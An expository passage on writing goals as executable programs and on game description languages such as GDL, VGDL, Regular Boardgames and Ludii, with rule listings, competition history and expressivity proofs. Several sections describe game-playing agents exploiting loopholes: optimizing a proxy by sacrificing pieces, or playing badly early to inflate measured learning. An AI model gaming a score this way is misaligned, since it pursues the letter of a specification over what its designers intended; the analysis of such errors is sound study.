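# Writing human goals as executable game rules, and what formal game languages reveal

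## Goals, rules and scores as programs

A goal can be written as a computer program that reads a record of what a person, robot or other program did and returns a score for how well they met the goal. Game designers routinely write goals this way. So do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Writing goals this way is difficult because people usually rely on the listener to fill in much of what they mean, whereas a program scores exactly what its author wrote down.

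Game description languages are formal languages for writing the complete rules of a game, including the winning conditions, so that a computer can run them. People have written board games, card games and video games in them, and machines have played many of these games from the text alone. The languages therefore provide a long record of what happens when one person writes down a goal and a player pursues it. Here, the intention is what the person setting the goal wants to happen, whether or not it is written down. The specification is the executable statement of that goal: the rules, the end condition and the score.

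### The ball and the bin

Suppose someone in a bedroom tells a friend, "Get the ball into the bin from across the room." *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar sentence as its simplest example of a goal that a program can express. Almost any listener would understand that the friend is supposed to throw the ball, but the wording also allows the friend to carry it across the room and put it in the bin.

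The same goal can also be written as a test of the room's final state. The test's only condition, `(in bin ball)`, is true if the ball is inside the bin when play stops. Davidson and colleagues point out that typical goals in reinforcement learning, such as reaching a location, winning the game or placing an object in a given position, have this form.

Or the goal can be a program that reads everything that happened from start to finish. In a simplified version of the notation that Davidson and colleagues use, it looks like this:

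```
(then
  (once (agent_holds ball))
  (hold (and (in_motion ball) (not (agent_holds ball))))
  (once (and (in bin ball) (not (in_motion ball)))))
```

The words `agent_holds`, `in_motion` and `in` are predicates, statements about objects that are true or false at any moment. `once` matches a single moment, `hold` matches a period during which its condition stays true, and `then` requires the parts to follow one another. Together they describe a player holding the ball, then the ball moving with nobody holding it, then the ball lying still in the bin. To check for this sequence, a computer steps through the record while keeping its place in the program. When the player picks up the ball, the computer moves on to the line describing the flight. The player gets a point if the ball comes to rest in the bin, but if it comes to rest on the carpet, the attempt fails and the computer goes back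 to the first line.

If the player walks over and sets the ball down in the bin by hand, the final-state test passes, but the program gives no point because the ball never moved freely. The person who set the goal would probably call this cheating. In other cases, the three versions disagree in different ways.

| What the player does | The sentence, as its speaker meant it | Test on the final state | Program over the whole record |
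|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the ball in from across the room, and it stays there | Success | Pass | One point |
| Sets the ball down in the bin by hand | Failure | Pass | No point |
| Holds the ball over the bin and lets go | Failure | Pass | One point |
| Throws it in, takes it out for another try, then stops | Success | Fail | One point |

The row in which the player lets go above the bin is a problem for the program. The ball falls freely for a moment and then lies still in the bin, which satisfies all three lines because none of them sets a minimum distance. The programmer can add a condition that the player must be at least two metres away when releasing the ball, and some of the games that Davidson and colleagues collected from volunteers restrict where a throw may start. But the speaker never mentioned two metres, and would have trouble explaining why it should be two rather than one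 and a half.

### States, rewards and games

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the parts of this example. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where the ball, the bin and the player are, and how fast each is moving. An *action* is what the agent (whoever or whatever pursues the goal) does in that state, such as taking a step or opening a hand. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run,

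τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T),

where s₀ is the opening state and s_T the last one. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that a point now is worth more than a point later. In these terms, the field's usual account of having a goal is simply maximising the return.

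No refinement can make the final-state test work, because it is a function f(s_T) of the last state alone. Suppose the player who put the ball in by hand then walks back to the far side of the room. That run ends in the same state as a real throw from there, so f must give both the same result. A goal program is a function g(τ) of the whole trajectory, so it can treat them differently.

A reward that depends only on the current step, which researchers call a Markov reward, falls somewhere in between. It can be given at the step when a thrown ball drops into the bin, but it can depend on where the ball was thrown from only if the state records that place. Such difficulties are one reason some researchers doubt that reward is the right way to represent every goal. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, grant that defining goals as reward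 maximisation is simple but judge it insufficient for people who have to specify goals to machines. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that reward signals cannot fully express every meaningful goal.

A game has the same parts and a few more. It is built on a transition system: a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that determines the next state when someone acts. An author then adds a list of players, the legal moves in each state, a condition for ending the game, and a payoff for each player at the end. The ball and bin become a one-player game if, for example, play ends after ten throws and the payoff is the number of points.

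*The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard formal version of a game, the extensive-form game, which arranges the states in a tree. The root is the opening state, each move leads down a branch, and play ends at a leaf. One function specifies whose turn it is at each non-final state, and another assigns each leaf a list of k real numbers, one payoff for each of the k players. An additional player called "nature" represents dice and other chance events and picks branches with fixed probabilities. For games with hidden information, such as those with hidden cards, the definition also lists which states a given player cannot tell apart.

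Payoffs in a game tree can depend on the final state alone because exactly one path leads from the root to each leaf. A leaf therefore identifies its entire history, and the thrown ball and the hand-placed ball from the bin example finish at different leaves. But nobody can write out the tree for a game like chess. Practical rules instead describe a state by a modest number of facts, and different histories that produce the same facts end in the same state. The rule writer then has to decide which parts of the past to keep. A chess state, for example, must record whether the king has moved, because a king that has moved and come back may not castle, even though the board looks the same as before.

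Descriptions of this kind can be very short. Soemers and colleagues describe noughts and crosses in about ten lines of Ludii, a language that uses everyday game terms such as *board* and *piece*. The game has two players, a three-by-three board and a piece for each side. A move adds a piece to an empty cell, and the player who completes a line of three wins. The description has no rule for a full board with no winner, so the outcome in that case depends on the defaults of the software that runs it. A reader needs both the description and the software to know the complete rules.

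### Two places where error enters

A *specification error* is a difference between what a person intended and what the specification rewards or allows. When the player drops the ball from directly above the bin, the program runs correctly and awards the point, but the person who set the goal wanted a throw. More practice will not fix such an error and may well make matters worse, since a stronger player is more likely to discover that dropping is easier than throwing.

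Behaviour can also fall short of a correctly specified goal. Even if the program includes the right condition on distance, the player may miss, or a learning system may have learned a throw that works only in the room where it practised. The remedy is practice or a better learning method, since rewriting the rules would not help.

It is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these has happened. A low score may mean that the player was poor or that the program failed to count good throws. When Davidson and colleagues built the interpreter, the software that runs their goal programs, they left out a few rare and complicated predicates. In those cases they tried to make the interpreter miss events that had occurred rather than count events that had not. That seems the safer choice if a machine is going to optimize the score, because the machine can collect a false point again and again,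 while an uncounted throw is only an annoyance. To find out which error has occurred, somebody has to compare the trajectory with the intention, which a computer cannot run.

Experts make specification errors too, or only narrowly avoid them. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) wanted a formula for how intelligently an agent plays across many games. They considered adjusting the reward an agent earns for the computing time it uses, but rejected this because a "hyperactive" agent could multiply a small reward by a large number by acting at random but extremely fast. Another option was to measure learning by the improvement from early attempts to late ones, but an agent would then do best by playing as badly as possible at the beginning.

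Schaul and colleagues' own proposal splits the available time into a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and an evaluation phase, in which they do. The agent decides when to make the irreversible switch. The game has to restart at that point, since otherwise an agent could wait until it was about to succeed, switch, collect the reward and stop. No agent had exploited any of these loopholes. The researchers found them by thinking about what a player would do with each formula, a method that can miss loopholes nobody thinks of.

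### Games as a test bed

Most goals outside games have no agreed list of what counts. If a manager asks for a better website, no rule settles whether a given change qualifies. The rules of a game are supposed to settle such questions, so a chess player doesn't need to consult the inventor's wishes. Schaul and colleagues define a game as "a rule-based formal system with a variable and quantifiable outcome", in which outcomes have different values and an agent can affect them by acting. They adapted this from the game scholar Jesper Juul, whose version also included a player who makes an effort, feels attached to the outcome and can negotiate over the consequences. They dropped the effort and attachment because a test of machine intelligence should not presuppose them, and they also dropped the negotiation. This last change matters here because two children with a ball and a bin renegotiate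 constantly ("that one doesn't count, you leaned"), which they can't do once the rules are a program.

When a game's rules are executable, a computer can play it many times very quickly, which helps expose loopholes. Schaul and colleagues reported that a research version of *Super Mario Bros* ran a couple of hundred games per second, and that simple board games could reach millions per second. At those speeds, a loophole that a random player hits once in 100,000 games would turn up in under ten minutes of Mario and almost at once in a simple board game. Players who are trying to win also have a reason to look for whatever the rules' author overlooked.

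Games are a somewhat favorable test of the method. Davidson and colleagues asked their volunteers specifically for games that one person could play and score, so the volunteers had already done part of the work of making a goal precise. The researchers concede that it is not obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program at all. If specification errors are common even in games, there is little reason to expect fewer elsewhere.

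### From Pitrat to the 2005 competition

The idea of giving a machine the rules and leaving the rest to it predates the languages now in use. Kowalski and Szykuła (2020), in *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, trace it to the General Problem Solver, a program from 1959, and name two early systems for games that resemble chess. The first, published by Jacques Pitrat in 1968, could in principle play any such board game once it had the rules.

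*METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) describes a program that made up the rules as well. The program drew the size of the board, the complexity of the pieces and the ways they move from probability distributions. It wrote every rule from White's side and turned the board around to get Black's, so both sides had the same rules. A player might win by eliminating certain pieces, by leaving the opponent without a move, or by getting a piece to a particular square. This class of games included most aspects of chess, checkers and the Japanese game shogi.

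The new rules were meant to keep programmers from studying the game in advance. Pell argued in *METAGAME*, a companion report, that humans were doing most of the analysis in computer game-playing, which left the interesting questions untouched. Pell was not certain that new rules would be enough to change that. The class of games was still narrow, and a naive but fast program might beat more sophisticated ones, so it would take a tournament to find out.

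In 2005, Stanford researchers launched a regular tournament, the International General Game Playing Competition, and a common logic-based language for the rules, the Game Description Language (GDL). In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) credit the tournament with reviving interest in general approaches to game playing. Kowalski and Szykuła date the start of general game playing as a proper research field to 2005.

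## How game description languages state rules, and how competitions use them

GDL describes a position in a game as a list of facts, and the rules as logical statements about which facts hold when. Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) mention an earlier game description language, Gala, which was used only to feed games to a program that computed optimal strategies. GDL was the standard language of the field for about a decade.

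### Tic-Tac-Toe in GDL

*New Trends in General Game Playing* (Thielscher, 2009) gives a full set of rules for Tic-Tac-Toe, which the listings here follow with small changes of notation. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, `<=` means "holds if", and `b` stands for blank.

```
role(xplayer)
role(oplayer)

init(cell(1,1,b))          (and the same for the other eight cells)
init(control(xplayer))

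legal(P, mark(R,C))  <= true(cell(R,C,b)) and true(control(P))
legal(xplayer, noop) <= true(control(oplayer))
legal(oplayer, noop) <= true(control(xplayer))
```

The keyword `role` names the players, and `init` lists the facts that hold at the start, when every cell is blank and it is X's turn. `true` refers to facts in the current position. `legal` defines the permitted moves, which here allow the player whose turn it is to mark any blank cell. In GDL every player moves at every step, so the waiting player needs a move too. Here that move is `noop`, which has no effect.

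```
next(cell(R,C,x)) <= does(xplayer, mark(R,C))
next(cell(R,C,o)) <= does(oplayer, mark(R,C))
next(cell(R,C,V)) <= true(cell(R,C,V)) and does(P, mark(J,K))
                     and (R ≠ J or C ≠ K)

next(control(oplayer)) <= true(control(xplayer))
next(control(xplayer)) <= true(control(oplayer))
```

`does` refers to the moves the players have just chosen, and `next` defines the facts of the following position. Two of these rules place a new mark, a longer one keeps the contents of every other cell, and the last two pass the turn.

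```
row(V)      <= true(cell(R,1,V)) and true(cell(R,2,V)) and true(cell(R,3,V))
column(V)   <= true(cell(1,C,V)) and true(cell(2,C,V)) and true(cell(3,C,V))
diagonal(V) <= true(cell(1,1,V)) and true(cell(2,2,V)) and true(cell(3,3,V))
diagonal(V) <= true(cell(1,3,V)) and true(cell(2,2,V)) and true(cell(3,1,V))
line(V)     <= row(V) or column(V) or diagonal(V)
open        <= true(cell(R,C,b))

terminal <= line(x) or line(o) or not open

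goal(xplayer, 100) <= line(x)
goal(xplayer, 50)  <= not line(x) and not line(o) and not open
goal(xplayer, 0)   <= line(o)
```

`terminal` defines when the game is over, and `goal` gives a player's payoff as a whole number from 0 to 100. Adding the corresponding goals for O completes the game. The game's author made up all the other words, including `cell`, `control` and `line`.

GDL restricts where its keywords may appear. According to *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025), `role` may appear only in plain facts, `init` and `next` only to the left of the arrow, and `true` and `does` only to the right. A rule can therefore depend on the current position but cannot change it. Further restrictions, mainly on "not", ensure that the rules have exactly one set of consequences, so programs that reason correctly always compute the same legal moves.

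A GDL description has to define even the arithmetic it uses. If a game ends after a fixed number of moves, the description must state that 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1, and so on up to the limit. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014) compares GDL descriptions with ordinary rulebooks, which leave out arithmetic and well-known conventions because readers already know them.

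### Working out one move by hand

The opening position consists of ten facts, nine for the blank cells plus `control(xplayer)`. X may mark any cell, while O can only play `noop`. If X marks the centre, the facts `does(xplayer, mark(2,2))` and `does(oplayer, noop)` join the ten, and the `next` rules produce the new position.

The rule for X's marks gives `cell(2,2,x)`. The rule for O's marks gives nothing, because O did not mark a cell. The long rule then has to be tried on each of the nine blank cells. It keeps a cell blank if the new mark is in a different row or column, so `cell(1,1,b)` and seven other facts carry over. The centre matches the new mark in both row and column, so `cell(2,2,b)` drops out. Because X had the turn, `control(oplayer)` holds next. The new state again has ten facts. It has no line and still has blank cells, so `terminal` does not hold and O moves.

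Thielscher puts the same procedure in one formula. Let P be the rules, S the current position and m the players' moves. Write S^true for the facts of S with `true` around each, and m^does for the moves with `does` around each. The next position is

u(m, S) = { f : P ∪ S^true ∪ m^does ⊨ next(f) },

where ⊨ means "logically implies". The old position appears in the formula only as a premise. Nothing in it survives unless some rule derives it again.

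### What happens when a rule is missing

In GDL, anything that the rules do not imply is false. This closed-world assumption saves a lot of writing, since nobody has to state that a blank cell contains neither an X nor an O. But it also applies to the next state, so a GDL author must state that pieces stay where they are between turns, which people explaining a board game don't mention. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the general difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

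Suppose the author forgets the long `next` rule. After X marks the centre, the only facts in the next state are `cell(2,2,x)` and `control(oplayer)`. No facts remain about the other eight cells, so none of them counts as blank. `open` therefore fails and `terminal` holds, and since there is no line, both players receive 50. The game now always ends in a draw after one move, but its rules are consistent, so a program can run them without reporting an error.

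One wrong letter has the same effect. If that rule contains `does(V, mark(J,K))` instead of `does(P, mark(J,K))`, V has to be both the name of a player and the contents of a cell. No value is both, so the rule never applies.

Other omissions are easier to notice. Without the rule that gives O the turn after X, neither player has the turn after the opening move. Neither can then mark a cell or even play `noop`, so the match stops.

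### The competition

When a match begins, a program called the game manager sends each player its role, the GDL description and two time limits. The start clock is the time before play begins, and the play clock is the time for each move. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) gives typical values of 30 to 120 seconds for the start clock and 5 to 30 seconds for the play clock. Thielscher's example allows half an hour to prepare and 45 seconds a move. After every step the manager reports what everyone played, and the players work out the new position for themselves. If a player runs out of time, the manager chooses a legal move for it.

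Genesereth and Björnsson say the competition usually had 10 to 15 entries. The games included checkers on a cylindrical board and Tic-Tac-Toe played on nine boards in parallel. According to CADIA, the Reykjavik University laboratory behind one of the entries, the 2007 preliminaries lasted eight days and covered more than 40 games. For the 2010 event, AAAI (2010), the AI association that hosted it, promised previously unseen games and excluded anyone affiliated with Stanford. The organisers did not restrict hardware, so a win was not always evidence of a better method. Kowalski and Szykuła recall a laptop playing against a cluster of computers.

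Organisers often scrambled the names in a description before sending it out. In Thielscher's example the two rules that pass the turn become

```
next(fiets(jij)) <= true(fiets(wij))
next(fiets(wij)) <= true(fiets(jij))
```

which is Dutch for "bicycle", "you" and "we". A person would struggle to recognise Tic-Tac-Toe in rules like these. A general game player loses nothing, because it relied only on the keywords and the logical connections between the other words, and these are unchanged. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's designers had to shape its inputs and outputs by hand, whereas general game players derive theirs from the description.

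A player that needs only the rules will also pursue exactly what they reward. The printed version of Thielscher's Tic-Tac-Toe is an example. Its definition of a line refers to `diagonal(M,W)`, with two arguments, but the tutorial defines only `diagonal(W)`, with one. In logic programming these are different relations. Nothing defines the two-argument version, so it is always false, and three marks on a diagonal do not win. A later slide has the line right, and any human reader would correct the slip without noticing it. A program given the printed rules would let its opponent complete a diagonal while it worked on a row of its own, which is good play under those rules.

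The goal values matter in the same way. With 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 0 for a loss, a player that maximises its average payoff has no preference between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. If a draw were worth 10, the same player would take the even chance. A rule writer who thinks of a draw as "neither side wins" may not realise that giving it a value also sets the player's attitude to risk.

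### How the winners played

Cluneplayer, by Jim Clune, won the first competition in 2005. It used general rules of thumb such as mobility, the number of moves available to a player, and spent the start clock playing practice games to decide how much weight to give each. In the 2006 final, a form of checkers in which players must capture when they can, it played to leave its opponent as few moves as possible. Genesereth and Björnsson report that the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually with no chance of recapturing. The game description correctly gave winning as the goal, but Cluneplayer had replaced that goal with a measure that was easier to calculate.

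The 2006 winner, Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, estimated how close a position came to satisfying the winning condition. It did this with versions of "and" and "or" that accept degrees of truth. An X in the centre of an empty Tic-Tac-Toe board satisfies part of four possible lines, an X in a corner part of three, and an X on an edge part of two. The program can therefore rate the centre highest without any strategy written for Tic-Tac-Toe. Thielscher thought the method particularly suitable for games with independent or partial goals.

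CadiaPlayer, by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and averages the goal values. To decide which move to try next, it picks the move i with the largest value of

vᵢ + C √(log n / nᵢ),

where vᵢ is the average payoff after move i so far, nᵢ the number of games that began with it, n the total number of games, and C a constant. The square root is large for moves that the program has hardly tried, so it keeps returning to them occasionally while spending most of its time on the promising ones. In one of Thielscher's illustrations, 60 games are split 4, 24 and 32 among moves that average 20, 65 and 80. The method requires no theory of what a good position looks like, only a way to run the rules and read the payoff at the end.

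The method greatly improved playing strength, and by 2013 nearly every general game player used some version of it. Ary won the competition in 2009 and 2010, and TurboTurtle won in 2011. A list kept by the University of New South Wales (UNSW) names TurboTurtle as the winner again in 2013 and Sancho in 2014. The organisers also held exhibition matches between the champion and a human. The human won the first match, but as of 2012 the machine had won all the others.

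*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) dates the competition to 2005–2016 and attributes GDL's decline partly to the amount of computation that logical reasoning requires and partly to the work of defining everything from scratch. Later languages dealt with these problems in quite different ways.

### VGDL and games that move in real time

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) is for two-dimensional arcade games. Its author describes objects and collisions, and never writes a rule for the whole position. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, list its four parts: a set of sprites (the objects in the game), a set of interactions, a set of conditions for ending the game, and a key that links the sprites to the characters in a text drawing of each level. Capturing a piece in a board game corresponds roughly to shooting an alien here, which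 takes one line:

```
alien missile > killSprite scoreChange=2
```

When an alien and a missile collide, the sprite named first disappears and the player gains two points. All other objects continue as before, so VGDL needs no rules about what persists. But it is easy to write the two names in the wrong order, and then the missile disappears, the alien survives, and the player still gains two points. The best strategy is then to shoot the same alien until the game ends. The faulty line looks as reasonable as the correct one, but a person watching the game would see the mistake at the first shot.

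Single words define much of a VGDL game. In an example from *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019), the type `RandomPathAltChaser` makes a Pac-Man ghost chase the player normally and flee once the player has eaten a power pellet. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), written by one of VGDL's designers, compares the language to HTML. VGDL is still in use, and *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (2026) translates its collision rules into explicit models of cause and effect.

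The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began in 2014 and used VGDL, but the players never received the VGDL text. In its planning tracks, they got a description of the current state and a forward model, which is a simulator for trying out actions. They had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. A player that took between 40 and 50 milliseconds lost its action for that tick, and one that took longer was disqualified. The organisers ranked entries on each game by how often they won, then by score, then by the length of the game. A player that kept collecting points without winning would therefore rank below one that won with few points.

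OLETS, a tree search program, won in 2014. YOLOBOT, which chose among several methods depending on the game, won four of the single-player contests between 2015 and 2018. A separate track withheld the forward model, so players could not run the rules and had to learn from experience. In 2018, on the first of that track's three games, the winning entry scored −2, 1 and −1 on the three test levels, while a player that moved at random scored −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. OLETS, which the organisers ran with the forward model for comparison, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1. At that time, access to the forward model helped players far more than the available learning methods did.

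Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2017), in *Regular Boardgames*, objected that this arrangement forces players to rely on simulation and rules out programs that study the rules, which they saw as contrary to the original idea. The difference is smaller for anyone interested in specifications, because the simulator runs the author's rules, including any mistakes, and the player can find a mistake by trial without reading the line that contains it.

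### Regular Boardgames and moves as sequences

Kowalski and colleagues designed Regular Boardgames (RBG) to make complicated board games fast. An author describes a move as a sequence of small actions at a current square. One move of a white knight in chess is

```
{wKnight} [empty] left up up {empty} [wKnight] -> black
```

A term in curly brackets tests what is on the current square, and a term in square brackets places something there. The sequence checks for a white knight, empties the square, moves one step left and two up, checks that the new square is empty, places the knight there and gives Black the turn. Captures are allowed if the second test lists Black's pieces as well as `empty`. The full rules are a regular expression, a compact pattern that defines all the permitted sequences.

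The sequence lists only changes, and the rest of the board stays as it is. A single arrow at the end of the move passes the turn, whereas GDL needs separate rules about `control`. The likely mistakes are different too. The knight jumps over pieces because nothing tests the squares it crosses. If someone copies this pattern for a rook without adding tests along the way, the rook will also jump.

In RBG, a game ends when the player to move has no legal move, and each player's score is the value a variable holds at that point. The description of Breakthrough, a game in which rows of pawns race to the far side, sets the mover's score to 100 and the opponent's to 0 after every move, so whoever moved last wins if the game ends there. A player who captures the last enemy pawn therefore wins without a separate rule, because the opponent has no legal move. But if a description omits some kind of move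 by mistake, a player who has no other move available loses immediately, and the loss looks like a normal result.

### Ludii and the designer's vocabulary

Ludii takes the opposite approach to GDL's small vocabulary. Its everyday game terms, known as ludemes, include moves such as slide and hop. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii*, write the moves and the winning condition of Tic-Tac-Toe in two lines:

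```
(play (to Mover (empty)))
(end (line 3) (result Mover Win))
```

The Ludii description needs no rule for alternating turns, because players alternate by default. Also by default, Ludii declares a draw when the board is full and both players have to pass. A designer can enlarge the board by changing one number, while the GDL version needs many new or altered lines. Piette and colleagues also change Breakthrough's cells from squares to hexagons by changing a single parameter.

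This convenience depends on a very large vocabulary. Miernik and colleagues count a few thousand keywords in Ludii. Each keyword stands for Java code, and Ludii generates its grammar directly from that code. When a designer writes that a piece slides, the underlying code makes it stop at an obstacle. Piette and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off when they discuss speed. The more a game is optimised, they say, the shorter and less detailed its description tends to be.

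### Length, speed and mistakes

Piette and colleagues compared GDL, RBG and Ludii on the same games. They measured the length of each game's description in tokens (words and symbols), and speed as the number of random games a computer could finish per second. The RBG speeds are for its compiler, which turns the rules into a C++ program.

| | GDL | Regular Boardgames | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of Tic-Tac-Toe, in tokens | 381 | 101 | 24 |
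| Length of chess, in tokens | 4,392 | 641 | 548 |
| Random games of Tic-Tac-Toe per second | 85,319 | 473,372 | 545,567 |
| Random games of Connect Four per second | 13,664 | 174,034 | 78,925 |
| Random games of chess per second | 0.06 | 704 | 14 |

The table should be read with some caution. Kowalski and Szykuła could not reproduce a token count that Ludii's developers had published for the three languages, because the developers had not explained their method. They also ran chess in GDL at 45 games per second, using a more efficient description and a faster reasoning program, so the table's 0.06 is weak evidence about the language itself. Still, the differences in length seem too large to result from how the tokens were counted, and the listings show the same order. Newer speed results favour minimal languages. Regular Games, Miernik and colleagues' successor to RBG, typically runs 10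 to 20 times as fast as Ludii. It has a very small core language for the machine and a friendlier one on top for people.

Rules that are slow to run can also lead people to simplify a game. In English checkers a player may capture several pieces in one turn, but Kowalski and colleagues found no GDL version that allowed this. The most accurate one available, still called "checkers", split such a turn into single captures. The researchers explain that rules like this are difficult to write in GDL and slow to run, so people simplify them.

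Games that share a name often have different rules in different systems. When Kowalski and Szykuła examined an earlier comparison by Ludii's developers, they found that only 5 of the 14 games in a public version of Ludii had rules fully equivalent to those in RBG. In the original comparison, Ludii ran the mill game (nine men's morris) at 72,734 games per second and RBG ran it at 7,423. With a newer Ludii and more closely matched rules, Ludii ran 2,467 games per second and RBG ran 10,102. Kowalski and Szykuła helped design RBG and had an interest in the outcome, but a later comparison by Ludii's developers mostly agreed with them.

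None of the languages prevents mistakes. Kowalski and Szykuła write that errors turn up in all general game playing systems and sometimes go unnoticed for years. They found a subtle bug in every existing GDL version of Amazons, a game that many experiments had used. Miernik and colleagues report that Ludii's Backgammon sometimes ends a move too early, and that in its mill game a player with three pieces left cannot form a mill that captures. Both Ludii descriptions use familiar words, and a reader could easily approve them without noticing the errors.

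Kowalski and Szykuła recommend two automatic tests. One plays random games and records averages such as length and payoff. The other, called perft, counts the possible sequences of moves up to a given depth, and authors can compare the total with a published value or another implementation. Perft can catch the misprinted diagonal in Thielscher's tutorial. Correct Tic-Tac-Toe has 15,120 possible sequences of five moves, and so does the misprinted version, because no game can end before the fifth move. At six moves the correct total is 54,720, but the misprinted rules give 56,160 because games that X has won on a diagonal continue. To find the mistake, someone has to count far enough and have a correct total for comparison, which inventors of a new game don't have.

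### Chance, hidden information and knowledge

Original GDL covers only games without chance in which everyone can see the whole position, which excludes most card games. Thielscher, in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, removed both limits with an extension called GDL-II. It adds a special role, `random`, that chooses among its legal moves with equal probability, and a keyword, `sees`, for what each player observes. The manager no longer tells players what everyone did. If Alice is to see a card that she receives, the author has to write something like

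```
sees(alice, Card) <= does(random, deal(alice, Card))
```

The closed-world assumption applies here too, so if the game's author forgets the rule that lets Alice see her hand, she plays the whole game without seeing it. The descriptions also become long. Kowalski and Szykuła cite a translation from a specialised card-game language into GDL-II in which even a very simple game took hundreds of rules.

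GDL-III adds the keyword `knows`, so that rules and goals can depend on what players know. In a game where one player asks questions to find out a secret number, a GDL-II author can reward the player for announcing the right number, but a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful questioning. In GDL-III the author can withhold the reward from a lucky guesser by requiring that the player know the number. This condition holds only if the number is the same in every position consistent with what the player has seen. It depends on the available evidence, so a player who has seen enough to work out the number meets it even without having done so.

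## Which objectives a language can express

An author who has only GDL-II can still deny points to a player who guesses the secret number by luck. The author would have to go through every way the game can end, work out whether the player could have known the number by then, and write a payoff for that ending. This is tedious but it works, so in finite games GDL-III's `knows` keyword only saves labour. Many results about the power of languages likewise show that a description exists without making it easier to write.

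Which games an author can write down is a separate question from which objectives a score can convey to a player. The difference matters most when the player is a program that learns by maximising its score.

### Any finite game, one position at a time

Thielscher (2011), in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal*, proved that GDL-II can describe every finite extensive-form game move by move. The proof turns each node of the game tree into a single fact and each branch into a rule. If the opening state s0 has two branches and the second ends the game with a win, the description begins like this (without the `noop` moves):

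```
init(s0)
legal(player, 1) <= true(s0)
legal(player, 2) <= true(s0)
next(s1) <= true(s0) and does(player, 1)
next(s2) <= true(s0) and does(player, 2)
terminal <= true(s2)
goal(player, 100) <= true(s2)
```

The `random` role picks each of its legal moves with equal probability, so the author creates unequal odds by having several moves lead to the same outcome. For a coin that lands heads one time in three, the author gives `random` three moves, two of which lead to tails. To hide information, the author numbers each group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart and writes a `sees` rule that shows the player only that number.

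The resulting description is about as large as the game tree. The tree for Tic-Tac-Toe has 549,946 nodes, so this method needs more than half a million facts for a game that ordinary GDL describes in a few dozen rules. Chess takes a few kilobytes in ordinary GDL, but its description under this method would be too large to store.

Soemers and colleagues proved the same for Ludii. Ludii expects boards and pieces, so they drew the game tree as the board, with one copy for each player and an extra copy on which a neutral marker tracks the true state. Each player's copy has markers on every position that the game might be in, given what that player has observed. By default, Ludii reveals any place that a piece has just left, which would leak hidden information, so every move has to hide those places again. The researchers call the construction somewhat convoluted and doubt that it suits many real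 games. The 1,000 or more games that people have written in Ludii are better evidence of its practical range.

Neither proof helps an author write the game they have in mind. A universal language can express every faulty version of the intended game as well as the game itself. For example, Tic-Tac-Toe without diagonal wins is also a finite game, so GDL can describe it. To follow the proof's method, the author would need the complete tree of the intended game, and someone who already had that would have little need for a language. The proofs also leave some games out. Thielscher excludes open-world games, giving Scrabble as the example, and games that machines play with physical objects.

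### More power than anyone used

GDL's designers wanted a language for finite games, but its original restrictions allow more. They keep the set of facts finite at each step and do nothing to stop the facts from growing between steps. One rule is enough to show this:

```
next(count(s(N))) <= true(count(N))
```

A game's rules can turn `count(0)` into `count(s(0))` in the next position, then `count(s(s(0)))`, and so on without limit. Facts that grow like this can serve as unlimited storage. *The Game Description Language Is Turing Complete* (Saffidine, 2014) uses them to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each position in the paper's one-player game corresponds to a configuration of the machine, and the player has a winning strategy exactly when the machine accepts its input.

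No program can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts, so no program can decide whether an arbitrary GDL description is well formed. A well-formed game always ends, always offers each player a legal move before the end, and lets each player win in principle. Saffidine proposed a stricter rule that also limits growth from one step to the next, which makes well-formedness decidable. All the syntactically correct games in a collection of more than 500 from past competitions already satisfied this rule, so none of them needed the expressive power it removes.

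A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. Bonnet and Saffidine, in *On the Complexity of General Game Playing*, analyzed how hard it is to determine whether a player can force a win. For games with several players that obey the stricter rule, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the description. Even if the number of variables is fixed, the time can grow exponentially.

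### Rewards without memory

Most learning programs have no game tree whose leaves record the whole history. They receive a Markov reward at each step, written R(s, a, s′), where a is the action that leads from state s to state s′. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value from the starting state is

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ],

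where E is the average over chance events and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The program looks for the policy with the highest value. According to the "reward hypothesis", this is enough to capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by separating the task that a person has in mind from the reward that is supposed to convey it. They let the task take three forms:

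- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy;
- a ranking of policies, which can leave some of them unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a given length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, reach the halfway point within twenty".

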